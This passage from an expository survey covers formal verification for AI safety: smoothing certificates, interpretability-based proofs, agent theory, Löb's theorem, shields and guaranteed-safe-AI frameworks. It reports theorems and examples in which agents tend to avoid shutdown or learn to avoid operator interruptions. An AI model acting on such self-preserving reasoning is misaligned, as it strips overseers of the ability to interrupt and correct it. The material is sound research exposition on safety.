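Here p<sub>A</sub> is a lower bound on the probability that f gives the winning answer under noise, and p<sub>B</sub> is an upper bound on the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the number that a standard bell-curve variable falls below with probability p. The size of a change is its straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

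If p<sub>B</sub> is 1 − p<sub>A</sub>, the formula becomes R = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>). With σ = 0.25 and p<sub>A</sub> = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Suppose f gives answer A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other. If noise leaves the input on A's side 99% of the time, the input must be about 0.58 from the boundary, and moving it to the boundary makes A and B equally likely. Cohen and colleagues show that for any other f with the same p<sub>A</sub>, however complicated, the input must move at least this far before B becomes as likely as A.

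Nobody knows p<sub>A</sub> exactly, so a tester estimates it by sampling, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Suppose the tester has picked the most likely answer from an earlier sample, and f then gives that answer on all 3,000 noisy copies. By the 3/m rule, p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, so R is about 3.1σ. If f gives the same answer on all of three million copies, R rises only to about 4.8σ.

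For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues built a smoothed classifier that was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. That radius allows a change of half the full range to one colour value in one pixel, or about a third of one brightness step to each of the 150,528 colour values in a typical ImageNet input. In 2019 no other certified method worked on ImageNet.

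Smoothing thus covers a much wider class of classifiers than weight-based verification. But if a company certifies g and then ships f because f is faster, the certificate doesn't cover the product. The method also needs inputs to which one can add noise, and one can't add 0.25 to a word. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that can be used to certify regions of other shapes, as well as negative results about the method.

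### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Knowing what a network's parts are for can shorten a proof, but case splitting doesn't use this knowledge. In the two-input network, suppose each input is either 0 or 1. The left relu then detects when x<sub>1</sub> is 1 and x<sub>2</sub> is 0, and the right relu detects when both are 1, so their sum is x<sub>1</sub>. This suggests a proof for all inputs between 0 and 1. The left relu is never more than x<sub>1</sub>(1 − x<sub>2</sub>), and the right relu is never more than x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>. These bounds add up to x<sub>1</sub>, so the output is at most 1.

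This proof doesn't need to consider separate cases for the output. Suppose a larger network adds up 50 such pairs, each with its own inputs. Listing every on/off pattern would produce 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) cases, while the argument based on understanding how each pair works takes 50 short steps.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tries this on one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. The property to be proved is a lower bound on accuracy over all possible lists, so it covers the whole task, unlike robustness near one example.

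Suppose such a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 64<sup>4</sup> possible lists, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is long. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and then copy it. If we ignore the order of the earlier numbers, each attention comparison depends only on the last number in the list, the largest number and one smaller number, so there are at most 64<sup>3</sup> combinations, about 262,000.

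The shorter proof is less exact because it checks the competitors separately and then has to assume that they all distract the model as much as possible at once, even if no real list contains that combination. The accuracy it proves may therefore be lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better allows proofs that need less computation, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds.

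The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call structureless errors. A trained network never matches a neat explanation exactly, and the small differences in its weights follow no pattern. Checking each difference would lengthen the proof, so a short proof treats every difference as having its worst possible effect. These worst cases compound with each step of the calculation. They also couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about what the model outputs once it has attended to a number, and they left larger models to future work.

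*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. Nobody has to trust the explanation, because if it is wrong, a sound verifier gives a weak bound, not a false one. Suzuki and Wang's minimum length for complete explanations doesn't prevent such proofs from being short, because an accuracy bound leaves most of the network's behaviour undescribed. For the same reason, a proof of 95% accuracy doesn't identify the inputs in the other 5% or show whether they are the dangerous ones. *Evaluating Explanations* also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu, Jaburi and their colleagues.

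### Why nobody verifies "harmless reply"

Most properties researchers prove are inequalities between numbers. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for stating and checking theorems about neural networks in the proof language Lean, includes robustness margins, limits on outputs and stability conditions for control systems. These are natural specifications for a network that steers an aircraft, because its inputs and outputs are physical quantities.

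Correct behaviour is harder to specify for image classifiers. Nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels show a cat, so researchers start from one photograph with a known label and require the same label for all images close to it. This property is local, and it can hold even when the classifier's label is wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses randomised smoothing to certify regions in which a smoothed classifier always gives the wrong label an attacker wants.

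Katz and colleagues also define a global version, in which any two nearby inputs must produce similar outputs. They check it with two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region. They could do this only for small networks. The control-system benchmark in the 2026 competition also covers each system's whole range of states, but those systems have only two to six inputs.

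Even a simple numerical specification can be wrong. Another ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring instruction when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The developers later decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction.

Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP is the closest to harmless conversation. It uses questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts these lists into two classes. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence in one class and drew the smallest box that contains their lists. The specification requires the network to assign every point in the box to that class.

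This property held for 418 of the 1,080 boxes. A violation may not mean that a real sentence fools the classifier, since many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. Most importantly, it concerns how a filter classifies a request, not whether a chatbot's reply is harmless.

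One could instead use a second network as the judge. Another benchmark in the competition does this for images. One network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the two distances to be close. For chat, the second network could score replies for harm, and "harm score below 0.1" would be a numerical property. But, like Kang and colleagues' risk bound, the proof would not cover any harm that the judge fails to detect.

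The proof would also have to cover a much larger calculation. The winning tool left 77 of 200 tasks unsolved on the vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters. A small chat model with 7 billion parameters has about 90,000 times as many. Because a chat model writes one token at a time, a proof about all replies of up to 1,000 tokens must cover up to 1,000 linked runs of the network, with a choice among thousands of tokens after each run.

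## What changes when the system is defined as an agent in an environment?

While a chat model writes a reply, each new input is the previous input plus the token it just chose. An agent's next input also depends on the world it acts in. If a warehouse robot drops a box, its later camera images show the dropped box. The robot's weights are enough to prove what it does for a given camera image, but proving which images its actions will lead to also requires a description of the environment.

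### Policies, Markov decision processes and AIXI

A history is the sequence of everything an agent has observed and done so far. A policy π gives the probability π(a|h) of each next action a after a history h. Any system that fits Suzuki and Wang's definition is a policy if its inputs are histories and its outputs are actions. Defining a system as an agent therefore hardly narrows the class of systems, but it adds an environment and, usually, a goal.

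The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. This chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Most MDPs also give each state a reward. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts γ<sup>t</sup> times as much as one now. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much.

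Multiplying the policy's probabilities by the transition probabilities gives the probability of any history, so a specification can now cover long-run consequences. For example, "the robot never blocks the fire exit for more than a minute" and "the assistant never reveals the whole password, even in parts" are both properties of histories.

Defining the system as an agent requires more assumptions. Someone has to specify the goal, and behaviour alone doesn't determine it. A robot that keeps walking into a wall may have the goal of hitting the wall, or it may be trying to go through a door that its map wrongly shows there. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. He also gives the classical argument for treating agents as maximisers, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It states that if an agent can compare any two gambles and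 its preferences obey three further consistency conditions, it acts as if it were maximising the average of some numerical utility. Finding out whether a trained network meets those conditions requires empirical evidence.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes these assumptions to their limit. The environment is unknown, so AIXI assigns a weight to every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and AIXI discards the program as soon as it contradicts the history. Suppose only two programs remain, with 10 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so AIXI gives the shorter one a probability of 8/9.

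These weights produce a probability ξ(e|h, a) for each next percept e, which is an observation together with a reward r. AIXI then plans ahead to a fixed final step by calculating

V(h) = the maximum over actions a of the sum over percepts e of ξ(e|h, a) × (r + V(hae)).

Here hae is the history after the new action and percept, and V is 0 after the final step. AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum.

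No program can compute AIXI, because determining which programs ever produce another percept would require solving the halting problem. AIXI is therefore outside Suzuki and Wang's class, and theorems about it describe an ideal agent. AIXI also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a badly chosen language can make AIXI assign such a high probability to disaster from exploring that it never explores.

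### Why most rewards favour staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses MDPs to examine an old worry that an intelligent agent would resist shutdown and gather resources whatever its goal. The paper assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes and a policy that is optimal for its reward.

For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left road leads to a state called Off, which it can never leave. The right road leads to a hallway, from which it can go to Room A or Room B and stay there. The three end states get independent random rewards from the same continuous distribution. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the end state with the highest reward, and each is equally likely to have it. The right road is therefore optimal two times in three because it leads to two of the three end states,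 even though the agent has no preference for survival itself.

This depends on the agent giving weight to long-run rewards. If γ is close to 0, the agent compares only Off with the hallway, and each choice is optimal half the time.

The theorem doesn't actually need random rewards. Take any three different numbers, such as 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to the end states in every possible order:

| Off | Room A | Room B | Optimal road |
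|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by a count like this one. For any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of end states as favour the smaller. The proof pairs the rearrangements by swapping the rewards of Off and Room A, which turns every case where left is strictly better into one where right is. The general theorem requires that some such swap fit the smaller set of long-run outcomes inside the larger one, and that the outcomes in these two sets share no states with any other outcome that could be strictly best.

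They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward the agent can obtain from there. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2 and the hallway 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two random rewards. The action that leads to more power isn't always optimal, though. In one of their examples, it is optimal only a third of the time, because it keeps three end states available but the alternative reaches two of them more directly.

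The shutdown result is a special case of a broader one. Agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay for ever, as long as there are other such states. In the toy example, Room A, like Off, is optimal only a third of the time. Off differs from Room A only in that an agent can't pass through it on the way to somewhere else, so an agent that is to end up elsewhere has to avoid entering Off at all.

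The count also depends on which differences the states record. Suppose a robot can stop in any of five rooms and either stay on or shut down for good there. Five of the ten end states are then shutdowns, so half the reward arrangements favour shutting down in one of the rooms. The theorem still holds for each shutdown state separately, but it no longer implies a tendency to stay on.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

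Trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality requirement and considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is n-retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if each parameter that makes A likelier than B has n rearrangements that make B likelier than A, and no two such parameters share any of these rearrangements. Therefore, at least n times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A.

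At the fork, an optimal agent is 2-retargetable from Off to the two rooms. So is an agent that tries each option a limited number of times, estimates the rewards and chooses the option with the highest estimate, provided its mistakes don't depend on which option is which. An agent that picks an end state at random also qualifies, because it ends up in a room two times in three, but an agent that always chooses Off does not. "Seek" is an odd word for picking at random, so the paper's title is stronger than its definition.

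The counting argument still works without optimality, but it now requires showing that a given procedure is retargetable, and over what. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that begins at the top of a ladder. Suppose the player dies unless the first action is "down". A procedure that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is 4-retargetable from "down" to the other four actions, so the player dies for most reward functions. If the procedure instead maximises the reward of the final screen, the player usually survives, because far more screens are possible for a living player.

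DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of one video game. Changing which items earn points doesn't make it leave, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable. This seems plausible, since training methods are useful partly because developers can apply them to many different tasks.

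One objection is that a trained agent may not pursue its reward. Turner and Tadepalli accept in a footnote that reward changes the network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will try to obtain reward in new situations. Levine likewise cites experiments in which trained agents pursued something else once their surroundings changed. The retargetability theorem partly avoids the problem, because it only requires that rearranging the rewards change the outcome in the right way. Nobody has shown that rearranging the rewards does this for a large chat model or a robot.

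I think the more serious objection is to counting reward functions equally. Of all the ways to assign scores to the possible texts of 1,000 characters, almost all give the highest score to gibberish. Yet chat models don't write gibberish, because developers don't choose scores at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage power-seeking. That is a reason to check a proposed reward carefully, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely a real system is to resist shutdown.

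### When the learning rule decides

An agent can also learn to resist shutdown because of the way it is trained. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, consider a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching earns more, but when it rains an operator interrupts the robot and sends it back in. They ask whether the robot will learn to avoid the interruptions.

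Suppose sorting earns 6 and fetching earns 10, an interrupted trip earns 0, and the operator interrupts half of all trips once the robot is in the yard. Two standard learning rules treat this differently. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After moving to a new state s′, they shift the old estimate towards these targets:

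- Q-learning: r + γ × the largest value of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually takes next

If γ is 1, "pick up a box" in the yard has a value of 10 and "go back in" has a value of 0. Q-learning uses the larger value, so its value for going outside approaches 10 and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, which is "go back in" half the time. Its value for going outside approaches 5, which is less than the 6 for staying indoors, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

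The two robots differ in how they change, but they behave identically whenever their tables are identical. At such a moment, neither a test of their current behaviour nor a proof about their current tables could distinguish them.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it comes to act as it would if it expected no interruptions. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite MDPs, as long as interruptions leave the agent enough chances to keep trying every action. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed. They also construct a safely interruptible agent for all deterministic computable environments, but no program can compute it.

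The drawback is that the robot learns nothing from being interrupted, so it will go out into the rain every time and the operator will have to fetch it. The guarantee also depends on where we draw the line between agent and environment. In the example, the operator overrides the robot's choice of action. If the operator instead lets the robot choose "pick up a box" and then carries the robot indoors before it can finish, the interruption is part of the environment. The value of picking up a box then falls to 5, and the robot using Q-learning stays indoors too.

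### Agents defined by what they can achieve

A definition can also leave out the learning rule and the reward, and require only a level of skill. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a policy that receives a goal along with the history. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then press the lever", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

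They prove that anyone who can query such a policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 1/2 and n = 201, the error is at most 5 percentage points if the agent achieves the best possible success rate, and at most 10 if it is only guaranteed a quarter of that rate. So even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model, provided its guarantee covers long enough goals.

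For example, suppose pulling a lever produces a ticket 30% of the time. We offer the agent a choice of two goals. It can press a red button and then get at most k tickets from 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then get more than k. If k is 20, a perfect agent presses blue, and if k is 40, it presses red. It switches from blue to red between k = 29 and k = 30, so we can infer the lever's success rate of about 30% from the agent's choices, without pulling the lever ourselves.

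Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at reaching goals in a single step, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. Such an agent may prefer one lever to another, but it could have the same preference whether the levers' success rates were 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied the definition. The average error still fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, but success in a toy environment is weak evidence of how well extraction would work for a household robot.

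*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, if δ is below 1/2. Above that, an agent could choose between red and blue by coin toss every time. It would always get at least half the better option's chance of success, and nothing could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for deterministic agents even if they are good only at goals that offer a choice of two sequences, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

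His theorem for partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. After its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random for as long as it takes, so it only needs to know which option is more likely to succeed. It may achieve a goal without detecting that it has. If goals instead refer to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the hidden transition probabilities. The theorem might also fail if there were a penalty for slowness.

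"Contains a world model" therefore means that the policy determines the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues add that this doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. They hope that safety methods that need a world model to check an agent's plans could use one extracted in this way.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine describes, requires a different skill of the agent, the ability to cope when someone changes how the environment works. A thermostat lacks this skill, because it will keep chilling a cold room if you connect it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. An agent that chooses nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of such changes must encode which things cause which, at least among the things that affect its score.

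Unlike the black-box bounds, the world-model theorem derives a lot of information from a policy's outputs alone, because it assumes competence on every goal up to a certain length, including goals nobody has tested. It also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. This rules out Off, which the agent can't leave, so the theorem doesn't apply to the environments in which Turner and colleagues derive shutdown avoidance.

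### When the agent is part of the world

All these definitions place the agent outside its environment and connect the two by a fixed channel for actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to someone playing a video game. The player is bigger than the game, can't be damaged by it, and affects it only through the controller. A robot, however, is smaller than its world and made of the same materials. It can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it, and other things in that world can alter or destroy it.

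Even in the shutdown theorems, the agent is outside the environment. In an MDP, Off is a state in which the agent itself is unchanged and continues to collect a reward at every step.

AIXI shows the problem most clearly. It isn't computable, but every program it considers is, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. Its planning formula also assumes that it will be there to choose the best action at every future step. It can learn that dropping an anvil on its own computer would produce a loud noise, but it can't represent that the anvil would end its calculations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state informal complaints like these precisely and prove that the failures occur. They focus on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so including actions in the predictions isn't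 enough to prevent the failures.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An agent that is part of the world can also build other agents, including improved versions of itself. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from certain axioms that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, so it tries to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe.

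Löb's theorem stands in the way. In Levine's notation, □φ means that a proof of the sentence φ exists. The theorem says that if a system of arithmetic proves "if □φ, then φ", it also proves φ itself. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ":

1. If L has a proof, the system can check it, and so can also prove that L is provable. Together, these give a proof of φ.
2. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
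3. By assumption, it also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". So it proves "if L is provable, then φ", which is L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 1, so does φ.

Now let φ be "deleting every file is safe". If the agent could prove that its successor's safety proofs are always right, it could prove φ, and could prove every other action safe too. So an agent whose axioms prove only true statements can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) describe this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. It arises even when the agent has only one design to check and that design is sound, whereas the undecidability of self-modification concerns one checker for all programs.

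An agent can get around this by giving its successor weaker axioms. Suppose system 2 is system 1 plus the axiom that system 1 proves only truths, and system 3 is built from system 2 in the same way. An agent with system 3 can trust a successor with system 2, which can trust one with system 1, but each generation can prove less than the one before. Alternatively, the successor can submit a proof with every action. The old agent can check each proof without trusting the successor in general, but it has to keep running for as long as the successor acts.

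The agent could also rely on something weaker than proof. Levine describes logical induction, which gives unproven sentences prices that work like probabilities. The prices must not allow any reasonably fast trader who risks a limited amount to make unlimited profits. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proves that such a system comes to trust its own later prices. However, the guarantee applies only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the method is far too slow to run.

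Löb's theorem can also be useful for proving cooperation. FairBot, another of Levine's game-playing programs, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ has a proof, each program can prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem φ has a proof, and both programs do cooperate.

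### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles address a different problem, which is how embedded agents can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. If two agents each try to predict the other perfectly, one can do the opposite of what the other predicts, as the program G does in the proof of the halting problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions randomly.

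The oracle answers questions of the form "Does program M print 1 with probability above p?" M may use random numbers and consult this same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Always answering "yes" is wrong, because M then always prints 0, and always answering "no" is wrong, because M then always prints 1. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, M prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy all such requirements at once, using the kind of fixed-point argument used to prove that games have equilibria.

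An agent with access to this oracle can include other agents with the same access among the programs it considers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this to build a version of AIXI whose possible worlds include some with other agents of its own kind.

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, although a program can produce a sequence of approximations that converges to one. Many different oracles also fit the definition. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road may both keep left under one oracle and both keep right under another. The agents therefore have to share the same oracle, and any theorem about them has to specify which one. The oracle also doesn't help an agent trust a successor's proofs, because it answers questions about what a program is likely to print, not about whether the successor's axioms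 are sound. These agents still act through a fixed channel, so their model still leaves out the falling anvil.

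## Can a guarantee hold whatever AI is inside?

The theorems about agents all assume something about the agent, such as that it maximises a reward or succeeds at every goal up to a certain length. One can instead leave the AI undefined and prove something about what surrounds it. If a separate program blocks every dangerous action before it takes effect, the proof of safety doesn't need to depend on how the AI chose the action. The proof then covers any AI, even AIXI, which no computer can run. But someone has to describe the world precisely enough to determine which actions are dangerous.

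### A shield on a small grid

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) puts such a program, called a shield, between a learning agent and its environment. The shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. For example, suppose a robot moves on this grid:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | floor | ice |
| 2 | floor | floor | ice |
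| 3 | floor | floor | pit |

At each step, the robot chooses up, down, left or right. If it moves into an outer wall, it stays where it is. On ice, it may slide one square down instead of moving in the direction it chose. The specification is that the robot never enters the pit.

To build the shield, start with the eight squares other than the pit. Then repeatedly delete any square where every action might take the robot out of the squares that remain:

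1. Delete C2, because the robot might slide from there into the pit whatever it chooses.
2. Delete C1, because the robot might slide from there into C2.
3. Stop, because from each of the six floor squares the action "left" keeps the robot on the floor.

The shield blocks every action that might take the robot off these six squares, which here is only "right" in column B. If the robot starts on one of them, every permitted action keeps it on them, so it never enters the pit. It always has a permitted action, because the procedure deleted every square without one. The proof works for a trained network, a random controller and a controller trying to reach the pit.

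A filter that checked only one step ahead would fail. It would let the robot move from B1 to C1, since C1 isn't the pit. The robot might then slide to C2 and on into the pit, and by then the filter would have no safe action to substitute.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as minimally interfering, meaning they step in only when the system would otherwise violate the specification. The grid shield meets a worst-case version of this standard. It blocks an action only if no controller could guarantee safety afterwards, even if the robot might still avoid the pit by luck. For example, if the ice makes the robot slide half the time, a robot that enters C1 and keeps choosing "left" falls into the pit with probability 1/4. A designer could permit the move despite that risk, but over ten entries into C1 the probability of falling rises to 94%.

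A developer can retrain or replace the robot's network without a new proof. *Follow the STARs* points out that if the specification is instead part of the training, the developer has to repeat the work whenever the specification, the environment or the rewards change. Alshiekh and colleagues also found that the shield improved learning in most of their experiments. But the shield doesn't make the robot useful, since a robot that bumps into the left wall for ever still satisfies the specification.

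The procedure has to consider every state, which limits it to small models. An agent alone on a 100-by-100 grid has 10,000 possible states, but adding ten boxes that can each be on any square raises the number to 10<sup>44</sup>. Designers therefore calculate shields for a simplified model of the environment.

### When the model of the grid is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their method. They argue that a model is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, because without one there is no way to know which actions to permit.

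Suppose B3 actually slopes towards the pit, so a robot there may slide in. The shield lets the robot move down from B2 to B3, and it falls into the pit. The theorem is still true, but it is about a grid where B3 is flat. If the model includes the slope, the procedure deletes B3 as well, and the shield also blocks "down" in B2 and "right" in A3.

If the designers don't know whether B3 slopes, they can include the slope as a possibility. The guarantee then holds either way, but the robot loses the use of one square. Including too many possibilities can leave no safe squares at all. If the robot might slide one square in any direction from anywhere, the procedure deletes B3 and C2, then A3, B2 and C1, and eventually all eight squares. A useful model has to include everything that could happen in the real world and still leave some actions safe.

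### Programs that come with a proof

A shield must determine which actions are safe, whereas proof-carrying code leaves that work to whoever supplies the program. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) credits the idea of proof-carrying code to George Necula's 1998 thesis.

For example, suppose a program receives a whole number i and reads entry i of a list whose entries are numbered 0 to 9. The recipient forbids the program to read outside the list, because the neighbouring memory may contain a password. The program first checks that i is between 0 and 9, and stops if it isn't. The recipient's checker derives a statement from the code that, if true, makes the program safe: "whenever i is between 0 and 9, entry i is in the list". The supplier sends a proof of this statement, and the checker checks each line. If someone changes the 9 in the program to 10, the checker derives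 a different statement, which is false because the list has no entry 10. The old proof doesn't prove this new statement, and no valid proof of it exists.

The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier, so the supplier can be an AI system that nobody understands. Tegmark and Omohundro emphasise that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and that checking a proof takes little computation. People would write the specification, with help from AI. The AI would discover a method and write the program and the proof.

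This avoids having to prove anything about billions of weights, but the program that runs is usually not the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs generally won't be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify easily. What a network has learned would first have to be converted into ordinary code, and they hope AI tools for analysing networks will make this possible. For a chat model, this conversion is the most speculative step of the plan.

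They also extend the idea from programs to machines. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a rule before a device acts. Without a proof of safety, a graphics processor might not run code and a drone might not take off. In a scenario they take from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a report by the Center for AI Safety, terrorists use AI to design, manufacture and spread a virus. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any of these points.

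A proof is only as good as the rule it uses. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the launch system followed the access rule would have been correct throughout those years, because anyone who typed eight zeros had valid credentials.

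### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts shields, proof-carrying code and similar methods into one framework. A world model describes how the AI's output would affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model. In the grid example, the world model is the map with its rules for ice, the specification is "never enter the pit", and the verifier is the deletion procedure. As in a Markov decision process, the world model lets a specification cover outcomes, such as whether two aircraft collide, and not just outputs.

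*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Bottom level | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
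| Specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The paper counts only the top three levels of verifier as strong. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it hasn't covered. At level 9, it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero. A high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, the digit filter reaches the top level for world models, since "never shows a digit" holds in any world, but its specification covers very little of what people mean by safety.

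People are the hardest part of many world models. The paper suggests describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities. A model might allow a pedestrian to stop, turn or walk at up to two metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in every case.

The world model may also be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and an AI provably meets the specification in the model, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

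(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose a robot acts once a second and ε is one in a million. The bound is 92% for a day but only 55% for a week. The real risk may be far lower, because most errors in a model do no harm. But someone also has to justify the value of ε. By the 3/m rule, supporting "one in a million" with 95% confidence takes about three million independent observations without an error, or 35 days at one per second. The proof therefore still depends on sampling, although the samples now test the model of the world instead of the AI.

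*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that a self-driving car also monitor its assumptions and take backup action when they fail. Having a backup can simplify the proof. In the grid, the backup could be a controller that always chooses "left". It is then enough to prove that this controller is safe starting from each of the six floor squares. The AI can take any action that is sure to leave the robot on one of those squares.

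### Does the difficulty just move into the world model?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that we shouldn't expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines. He thinks that predicting whether a new sequence would produce a dangerous virus would require simulating a whole human body molecule by molecule. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, argues in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a large model's weights are intractable to reason about, and that reality is too complicated and too poorly understood to model.

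The objection about weights largely doesn't apply, because a gatekeeper checks proposed actions or programs, not weights. The objection about the world is harder to answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives three replies.

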